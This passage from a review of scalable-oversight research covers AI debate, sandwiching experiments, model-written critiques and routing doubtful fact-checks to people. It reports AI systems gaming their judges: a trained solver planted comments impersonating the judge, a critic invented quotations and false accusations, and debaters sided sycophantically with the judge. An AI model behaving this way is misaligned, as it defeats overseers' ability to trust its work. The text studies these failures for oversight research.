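The following year, Michael and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate did help judges. Skilled human debaters argued over several rounds about a story hidden from the judge, who was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent in consultancy. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help. By 2024 the models had improved, and Akbir Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that AI debaters could help too. With debate, human judges were right 88 percent of the time,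 compared with 60 percent without help, and AI judges' accuracy rose from 48 to 76 percent. When the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, the judges became more accurate.

These studies differ in several ways, including debate length, debater skill and what the judge could see, so they don't show which difference mattered most. Hiding the story from the judge probably accounts for a good part of the benefit. A judge who knows nothing about the plot can learn a lot from one genuine quotation, and the debater with the true answer usually has better passages to quote. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, which suggests that some of it comes from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested weak AI judges without hiding anything from them and found smaller,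 less consistent gains.

Training debaters is a stronger form of optimization than selecting good arguments. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael report the first success. They expected debates between better models to produce better verdicts as long as the models' ability to refute arguments improves with their ability to make them.

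### Judges with strong beliefs

Few people have an opinion about a short story they have never read, so testing for the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues requires questions on which judges have already made up their minds. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Each judged several claims before and after an exchange with GPT-4o, which could cite relevant sources. In a debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could question either. The researchers recorded 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

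| Correct verdicts (%) | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate improved both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 percentage points. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the final gaps between debate and consultancy. They differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and may have helped sceptics. The 4.7-point gap could also be due to chance.

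The consultancy results fit the earlier break-even calculation. When judges start out right 61.4 percent of the time, true arguments must be about 1.6 times as effective as false ones to keep accuracy from falling. Consultants who argued for the truth corrected 74.7 percent of the wrong answers they challenged, and those who argued for a falsehood overturned 50.7 percent of the right ones. That ratio is about 1.5, so accuracy fell slightly.

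Debate also helped people judge how much to trust their own verdicts. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence in a verdict and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they listened to only one adviser. The consultancy score was worse than the 0.25 they would have received by always reporting 50 percent confidence.

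This result is encouraging about prior beliefs, but the test was less demanding than it sounds. Before the exchanges, mainstream judges were only 2 to 4 points more accurate than sceptics, so a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor predictor of whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. Many of the claims were about details, such as how well homemade cloth masks block aerosols compared with surgical ones.

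### Ten unfamiliar technologies

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tied the questions more closely to the judges' existing beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges in each condition to hold the false general belief.

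The study divided 507 participants among five conditions. In the basic one, a person chose between two statements and rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Nobody judged more than one debate, so what a person learned from one couldn't affect their judgment of another. A second group was asked at the end about a different statement on the same topic, to test whether the correction carried over. A third group talked to a consultant. In the other two conditions, people read a debate and then discussed it, either with other people or with two AI models.

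| Procedure | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Only the basic debate and the two votes produced statistically significant improvements, each with a p-value of 0.028 after correction for multiple tests. The percentages for the basic debate are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before it and 53 after.

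The true benefit of debate may be smaller than 16 points. The debate group happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group, and a group that starts unusually low tends to rise when its members answer again, because some of them were guessing. People who read a debate before a discussion started near 50 percent and improved by 11 points if they were going to talk to other people, and by about 4 if they were going to talk to AI models. In final accuracy, debate led consultancy by 9 points, which could be chance in groups of this size. Rahman and colleagues' results point in the same direction and rest on many more verdicts.

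Judges' confidence after the debate was a useful but limited guide to accuracy. Among people who judged debates alone or before discussing them with others, 61.3 percent of final answers were correct, compared with 75 percent of the answers given with at least 85 percent confidence. A developer who trained only on those high-confidence answers would discard nearly three quarters of the data, and a quarter of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

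### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues calculated the group votes by sorting existing individual verdicts into groups, so the voting results are not independent evidence that debate works. Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest final accuracy in the study, 65.3 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for unweighted votes. That difference is about two groups out of 72. The weighted groups had also started higher, and both kinds of vote improved by 19.4 points.

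Combining the votes of a few modestly accurate judges improves accuracy only a little. If each judge is right 61.3 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right 67 percent of the time. Discussion produced no detectable improvement. People were right 63.0 percent of the time before talking to one another for up to ten minutes and 62.2 percent afterward. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent after people talked to two AI models, but the increase may be due to chance.

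Carro and colleagues could control AI panels more tightly. They told some judges to hold the true general belief and others the false one. The two camps differed by one member, and each was in the majority half the time. After a debate, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly 53.8 percent of the time, and panels of seven copies did so 56.3 percent of the time. The difference was not significant. This is roughly what we would expect from a jury whose members share an error.

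When copies of the same model had to talk until they agreed, their accuracy was 44.0 percent, compared with 49.0 percent when they voted, because judges who were right gave up their answers. In panels of seven identical models that did not have to agree, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the correct answer only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed five models and several demographic profiles, those figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. This supports the argument for diverse juries, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the different models from that of the profiles.

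### Why the AI judges gained less

The paper's title contrasts people with weaker AI models, which on the whole gained less from reading the same kind of debate. The table first shows judges with no assigned belief, then those the researchers told to hold the true or the false general belief.

| AI judge | No assigned belief, before and after (%) | Assigned belief, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
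| GPT-5.2 | 84.9, 90.4 | 51.5, 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9, 96.0 | 52.5, 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8, 91.3 | 50.3, 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4, 84.9 | 53.8, 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3, 79.0 | 52.3, 50.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3, 47.5 | – |

Among judges with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Two other small open models also lost accuracy, though not significantly.

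Much of the difference between human and AI judges comes from how accurate they were before the debate. The break-even ratio is the same as for consultancy. People were right 41.3 percent of the time, so debate helps them if it corrects wrong answers at more than 0.7 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3 percent of the time, so for it the ratio has to exceed 5.8. The facts were probably in the models' training data, as Carro and colleagues point out, so the models could learn little from a debate and had many right answers that it could spoil.

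The starting point can't explain the results of the judges with an assigned belief, who began near 50 percent. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these judges were given awkward instructions to answer from a given point of view but abandon it for good reasons, so a judge that stuck to a falsehood may only have been following instructions. Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar method. After COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o was right 78.5 percent of the time when given a participant's background and beliefs, compared with 69.8 percent without them.

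### Debaters who did not choose their lies

The most important limit of the study, which Carro and colleagues acknowledge, is that the debaters argued for statements the researchers had assigned, so the results describe how judges do on average, not in the worst case. A debater who has to defend one particular falsehood about supersonic aircraft can't choose an error the judge would miss, as Alice could when she put hers at 51 in the prime-counting game. The debaters also had no practice on these judges and no reward for learning what fools them.

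The same is true of Rahman and colleagues' experiment. An improvement from 41 to 58 percent, or from 63 to 70, is evidence that debate helps people with typical falsehoods, but it reveals little about the falsehoods that strong optimization would select. The statements in the later study were also fairly simple, and experts had not verified them.

In the original proposal, debaters choose what to argue and are supposed to find that honesty is the winning strategy. Experiments with assigned sides leave out this choice too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, and first established which side each model consistently took. They then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models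 tended to pick the judge's side over their own.

That is the sycophancy one would fear. But the models won more often when they argued for what they believed, which gives some support to the idea that lying is harder. The experiment had no ground truth, so it can't show whether judges reached better answers. It did expose a flaw in having debaters speak in turn, because the judge favoured whoever spoke second. The 2026 study used debates in which both sides write simultaneously, which avoids this problem.

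### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues removed both the hidden text and the assigned sides. In their experiments, a strong model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model that can see the whole problem judges whether the answer is correct. The comparison is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic.

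The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most answers are correct. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem instead of summarizing what the speakers had told it.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy and debate |
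|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions, but it remained significant. The last two gains in the table are indistinguishable from zero.

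The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in the three pairs that benefited, but not in the other two. In all five pairs, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them. This advantage is often assumed to be sufficient, but it was not enough to ensure that the model's checking would help the judge.

The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs also stopped checking for themselves once a critic had spoken, and reported the critic's view instead. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed together in the same two. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge*, adds mathematics problems and describes the dividing line between success and failure as a threshold in the judge's capability.

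Where debate helped, it mostly reduced how often judges accepted incorrect answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. They rejected about as many correct answers as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because each wrong answer a judge accepts trains the model to produce more like it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged.

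### Selecting for answers that survive criticism

Making a judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers does not guarantee better answers when a system is optimized for the judge's verdict. The research group Arcadia Alignment examined this with best-of-n selection in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and in some experiments up to 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model then estimated the probability that the solution was correct. Because every combination was scored, the researchers could calculate the effect of letting the proposer, the critic or both pick their best-scoring option from samples of different sizes.

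As in the worked example, when solutions to programming problems were selected only for the judge's approval, they won approval more often but were correct less often. When the judge also saw a critique, accuracy rose instead. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Giving the proposer more thinking tokens instead of adding a critic did not prevent the decline on programming problems. The main analysis covered only 28 problems, chosen because the model often got them wrong, though a second, random selection showed similar trends.

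In the worked example, with one flawed output in 1,000, the best of 1,000 candidates had an expected true value of −1.05. If a critic exposes nine out of ten flawed outputs and the judge rejects those, the expected value rises to about 1.79. With 10,000 candidates, it falls to about −0.9, because the critic has probably missed a flawed output among so many. An imperfect critic like this one delays the failure until there are ten times as many candidates, but doesn't prevent it. Some of Arcadia Alignment's curves were starting to bend downwards even with a critic, which may be an early sign of the same failure.

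Letting the critic optimize too, by choosing the most damaging critique, made no detectable difference to accuracy compared with a critic following ordinary instructions. The researchers suggest that they may not have optimized the proposer enough for a better critic to matter.

### Training against a frozen judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the verdicts that people supply in RLHF. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout training and could solve about 67 percent of the new problems used for testing. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

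In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward, r, was the share of favourable votes. In debate, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the vote and earned 1 − r. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure results, except in a third condition that rewarded correct answers directly.

The baseline model learned to hack the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and later in almost all. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.

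With a critic, the model did not pick up these habits, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the baseline and 77.3 percent with rewards for correct answers. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between an AI judge and an answer key. The 2-point gain over the baseline is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty.

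They give more weight to what happened after the peak. With further training, the baseline's accuracy declined, while debate's mostly held steady. Comparing peaks makes the baseline look too good, because a developer without an answer key can't know when to stop training. However, debate took longer to reach its best result, and only half of the training went into writing solutions.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

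Debate did not work at first. The critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or wrong, because the judge favored longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess. All three limits kept the game balanced.

A critic protects the training signal only while neither the critic nor the solver can win regardless of the truth. The earlier formula for approval shows why. Getting an answer right instead of wrong raises the expected reward by t − f, the gap between the judge's approval rates for correct and wrong solutions. If the solver has hacked the judge, t and f are both close to 1, and if the critic has, they are both close to 0. In either case t − f is close to 0, so the model gains almost no reward from getting the mathematics right.

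The limit is crude because a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Holding a persuader to short messages has the same drawback. Kenton and colleagues expect that, with current models and protocols, debate training will teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

A further experiment suggests that the judge limited progress more than the critic did. The researchers used the answer key to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. When they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

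They also made the judge weaker by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, the judge's accuracy rose to nearly what the ordinary judge had achieved with a single critique.

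### How the results fit together

Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker AI judge, but with different results. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. A critic has more to gain from inventing errors when there are few real ones to find, and the model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of their easier problems. They restricted its reasoning to make room for improvement.

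This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty of the problems. The two results are also more alike than they seem. Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated the judge until they limited how much it could write, and it bluffed when the judge was weak. In both projects, the solver could become more accurate even while the critic was misleading the judge, presumably because the judge still approved correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

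Differences in optimization pressure can also explain why rebuttals help more in some experiments than in others. Elasky and colleagues' critics were not trained to deceive the judge, so a rebuttal had little to correct. In the experiment with the weakened judge, the critic had learned to make false accusations, and rebuttals became valuable. The evidence on whether to train the critic is less consistent. Arcadia Alignment gained nothing from optimizing it, but Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that an untrained critic did no better than having none. This may be because a solver in full training has far longer to learn how to get past a fixed critic than one that chooses among a few dozen finished solutions.

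Hidden information matters most when nobody has optimized the debaters. It gives them something to tell the judge, and certified quotations limit how far they can lie. Without hidden information, whether debate helps depends on the gap in ability between the critic and the judge. The critic has nothing to add if the gap is too small, but if it is too large, the judge may be unable to follow the argument and believe whichever speaker sounds better. DeepMind's 2024 study also found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could explain their AI results, with Claude Sonnet 4 too close to the debaters and the small open models too far below them. The explanation doesn't fit their human judges as well, since they presumably knew less about the topics than any of the AI judges but still benefited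 from debate.

The people in these studies judged debaters that had never trained on human verdicts, and only AI judges evaluated the debaters trained with full reinforcement learning. The critic that won by writing at length had found a weakness in its AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The persuasion experiments suggest that human judges also respond to the sheer number of claims, but these debate experiments do not show what a critic would learn from thousands of rounds with human judges.

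## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts supervising a stronger model

Sandwiching uses existing models to test methods, such as debate, for helping people supervise a system that knows more than they do. Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*.

### Cotra's proposal

Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3. The model had far more information about illness than most people on a web forum, but it was trained to continue text, so it tended to write what a random internet user might write. A person with no medical knowledge would need a way to get the model's best advice and a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

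A sandwiching experiment recreates this situation in three steps.

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model could outperform one group of people but not another. The task should have no simple formula for success. The game of Go would not qualify, because its rules already determine who has won.
2. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model. Its members may use any help except the experts'. They can have other models explain technical terms or summarize papers, divide the problem among many people, ask the model to explain itself in simpler terms, or practise judging.
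3. The experts check the result. The non-experts have succeeded if their supervision worked as well as the experts' own would have.

For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code, or people who speak only English might supervise translations into French with only a dictionary to help them.

In the comments on her post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts must stay out of the second step entirely and that none of their data may enter the training. The non-experts are meant to be in the position everyone will be in once no human can check a system's work, except that in an experiment someone can find their mistakes afterwards.

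A commenter thought businesses had been facing this problem for centuries. An owner who knows no law has to get a good contract from a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. The commenter expected an owner with legal training to get a much better contract, and knew of no good solution for owners without it.

### The first experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the first experiment based on the proposal, run at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers simplified the proposal by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of the experts.

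One set of questions came from MMLU, which contains four-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, the reading questions that several of the debate experiments used. Most educated adults can answer the QuALITY questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers made participants non-experts by allowing them only five minutes.

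Ten people took part, five for each set. Each answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then another 100 alone. The researchers excluded one person from each group; one had scored 84 percent alone and the other 89. Both had outperformed the model, and the experiment needed participants who were weaker than it, but excluding them also made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless.

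| Correct answers (%) | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model clearly did better than either did alone. Their confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent on MMLU and from 38 to 75 percent on QuALITY, more than their accuracy did. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99 percent. About 16 of those 84 answers were wrong, while a well-calibrated group would have got about one wrong. On QuALITY, about 11 of 89 such answers were wrong.

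Participants learned to ask the model about each option separately and restart the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up. They still sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident, because they knew too little to challenge them.

The software revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could find out which methods worked. This made their job easier than supervising a system beyond all human experts, where nobody would have the correct answers. The feedback may not have mattered much here, since accuracy improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

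### What the participants already knew

Four years later, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) examined the transcripts to find the source of the improvement. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in MMLU conversations that ended in a correct answer, compared with 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

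Recchia and colleagues suspect that the result arose partly because people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the correlation doesn't prove that cross-examining the model did harm.

A rough calculation shows how far the simple strategy could go. Suppose people know 42.9 percent of the MMLU answers and guess among the four options on the rest. Alone, they will score 57.2 percent, as the participants did. Now suppose they ask the model instead of guessing, and it is right 57.2 percent of the time on those questions too. Their score becomes

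0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 = 0.756,

or 75.6 percent. The participants scored 75.4 percent.

Such a close match is partly luck, because a model probably does worse on questions that people also find hard. But the calculation shows that people could have achieved all of the improvement on MMLU without being able to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. They would have caught its mistakes only on questions they could already answer. As models improve, there are fewer questions on which people know something the model doesn't, and when none are left, someone using this strategy accepts every mistake the model makes.

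The strategy can't explain the improvement on QuALITY, because nobody knew the stories beforehand. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship on that task between the length of a conversation and the accuracy of the answer. A better and more encouraging explanation is that participants asked for quotations and checked them against the text, although this check requires a source that the model can't alter.

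### Questions that participants could hardly answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which prior knowledge would be little help. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three quarters of them. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

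Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the preliminary experiment in an extended version of the paper. Each of 192 online workers answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. Half first read two model-written arguments, one for each answer. The workers were right 55 percent of the time before any help. Afterwards they were right 69 percent of the time without the paired arguments and 73 percent with them. Someone who accepted the model's own answers would have scored 75 percent.

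By the earlier break-even calculation, which takes the model's answers as the starting point, an overseer does better than accepting every answer only by correcting wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate of spoiling right ones. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38 percent) in which the model was wrong. Since their overall accuracy was 71 percent, they must have gone wrong on about 18 percent of the questions the model got right. Their correction rate was therefore only about 2.1 times their spoiling rate, below the required 3.

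Even the 38 percent figure overstates how well people detected errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model happened to argue for the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants either drew contradictory statements out of the model or pieced the answer together from its replies. Oversight requires this skill, and people showed it in about a fifth of the cases where the model's own answer was wrong.

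Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve people's accuracy overall, although it did improve accuracy when the model was wrong, according to an unplanned analysis. It also made their stated confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Offering a £6 bonus for effective questioning had no detectable effect.

### Twenty minutes of research per answer

In the main experiment, people had much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers written by GPT-4. They stated how confident they were before and after reading each answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of them also received six research questions per answer, which GPT-4 had written to help people check it.

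Participants with the research questions were right 73 percent of the time, and those without them 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. After about 16 hours of research each, neither group did better than someone would have by accepting all 48 answers without reading them.

Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants often became more confident when their search turned up nothing that contradicted the AI. One participant researching a medical question concluded that the AI must be right because no source had specifically disputed it.

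Here, people's confidence in wrong answers rose on average. It should have fallen on average if they had weighed the new evidence correctly, although a small increase can be reasonable in individual cases after an unsuccessful search for errors.

Bias is probably only part of the explanation. Specialists reviewed the research questions for the twelve answers GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39 percent likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55 percent. Many would also have taken far longer than 20 minutes to research. A participant who researched a poor question and found nothing had not necessarily ignored any evidence. Recchia and colleagues note that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as debates over several rounds, or about expert judges.

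But people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. The pair usually did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction.

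### Critiques written by a model

The research questions showed people where to look for errors, while a critique points to a specific error, which is usually easier to confirm than to find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critiques at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained one model both to summarize an aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. Labelers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either without help or with up to eight of the model's critiques.

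Labelers found fault with 54 percent of the model-written summaries when working alone and 78 percent when they had the critiques. Some of this increase could have come from labelers accepting bad criticism. To check, the researchers asked other labelers to write misleading summaries with a hard-to-spot flaw. People found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of the criticisms valid in both conditions (73 and 71 percent).

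The help made a difference, but people still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. The results suggest that even large models could detect flaws in their own answers that they did not describe, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap closes as models get larger.

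In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, taking around 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

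CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who edited its critiques helped mainly by removing these false reports. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, and they removed the model's comments more often than they added their own.

CriticGPT learned from contractors' ratings of its critiques, which could have taught it to write criticism that merely sounds convincing. Raters who knew where a bug had been planted could check whether a critique identified it, which reduced this risk but didn't remove it. Longer critiques included more real problems but also more invented ones, so the researchers had to choose a balance between the two.

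### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

By 2025, an AI checker was clearly better than a typical paid rater at some everyday tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied one such task, deciding whether sentences written by the Gemini model were factually accurate. They used 1,918 sentences that carefully selected raters had already labelled. Their AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with the majority.

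| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with the lowest AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI checker | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

Individual people were right 75.1 percent of the time. They were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low, so combining the two gave better results than either alone. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

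The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. Showing only its search results and selected quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3 percent. This help was useful when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

These results fit the other experiments. Recchia's freelancers saw the model's answer before they did any research, and their research then tended to confirm it. Some of Bowman's participants noticed that asking for separate facts before an answer kept them from believing false claims. When people see evidence without a verdict, they can check it and have no answer to defer to. However, nobody has directly compared showing evidence first with showing the answer first on Recchia's questions, where much of the difficulty was finding the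 relevant evidence.

The benefits also faded as raters improved with practice. The evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance began to make their judgments worse. Single-session studies would miss this, and most of the experiments described here never tested the same form of help on the same people over time.

A more serious weakness is that people see only the cases the AI is unsure about. The figures imply that the checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences it judged with confidence, so more than half of its errors never reached a person. The method works if the AI reports its doubts honestly, but a system trained to win approval might learn to sound certain about the false claims that people would otherwise catch.

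### What the method cannot test

Sandwiching requires somebody who can recognise the right answer. One commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that people largely agree on how to judge medical advice but have no similar agreement about what it means for an AI to do good. Where that agreement is missing, there may be no experts who can grade the answers, because two thoughtful judges can reach opposite verdicts and neither is qualified to correct the other.

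Factual questions that no living expert can answer raise a different problem. Cotra argued that if the same aids worked in several subjects, for people at several levels of ability, there would be no particular reason for them to fail once a model became slightly better than the best human. This extrapolation is reasonable, but results so far have not carried over reliably even from one set of exam questions to another. People who chatted with a model scored higher than it did in Bowman's experiment but lower in Recchia's.

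Judges can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe that most studies record only whether judges reject flawed solutions, not whether they find the flaw. Someone who rejects a faulty proof because of its awkward wording is counted as correct, but would probably accept a well-written proof with the same fault. The researchers have published five collections of problems, in subjects from medicine to programming, with expert notes that can be used to check whether judges found the flaw.

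None of the models in these experiments had been trained to win the approval of the people judging its answers. They were mostly meant to answer correctly, or else people had planted the errors. In Wen's study, models trained to win a judge's approval misled reviewers far more often. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their open consultancy baseline. Roger, who introduced open consultancy in 2024, used the term for an adviser trained to convince its evaluator, but theirs had no such training. Cotra conceded that her proposed projects were not designed to expose a model that behaves well under supervision in order to cause harm later, although she hoped researchers would encounter milder versions of this first.

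A successful result may not last, either, if it depended on something that people knew and the model did not. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every method with simply accepting the model's answer, and repeating the comparison as models improve and questions get harder. The break-even ratio rises from 3 for a model that is right 75 percent of the time to 19 for one that is right 95 percent of the time. Overseers who fall short of that ratio can still be worth having if the errors they stop would do much more harm than losing the good answers they reject.

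## Whether human judgment can still serve as the target

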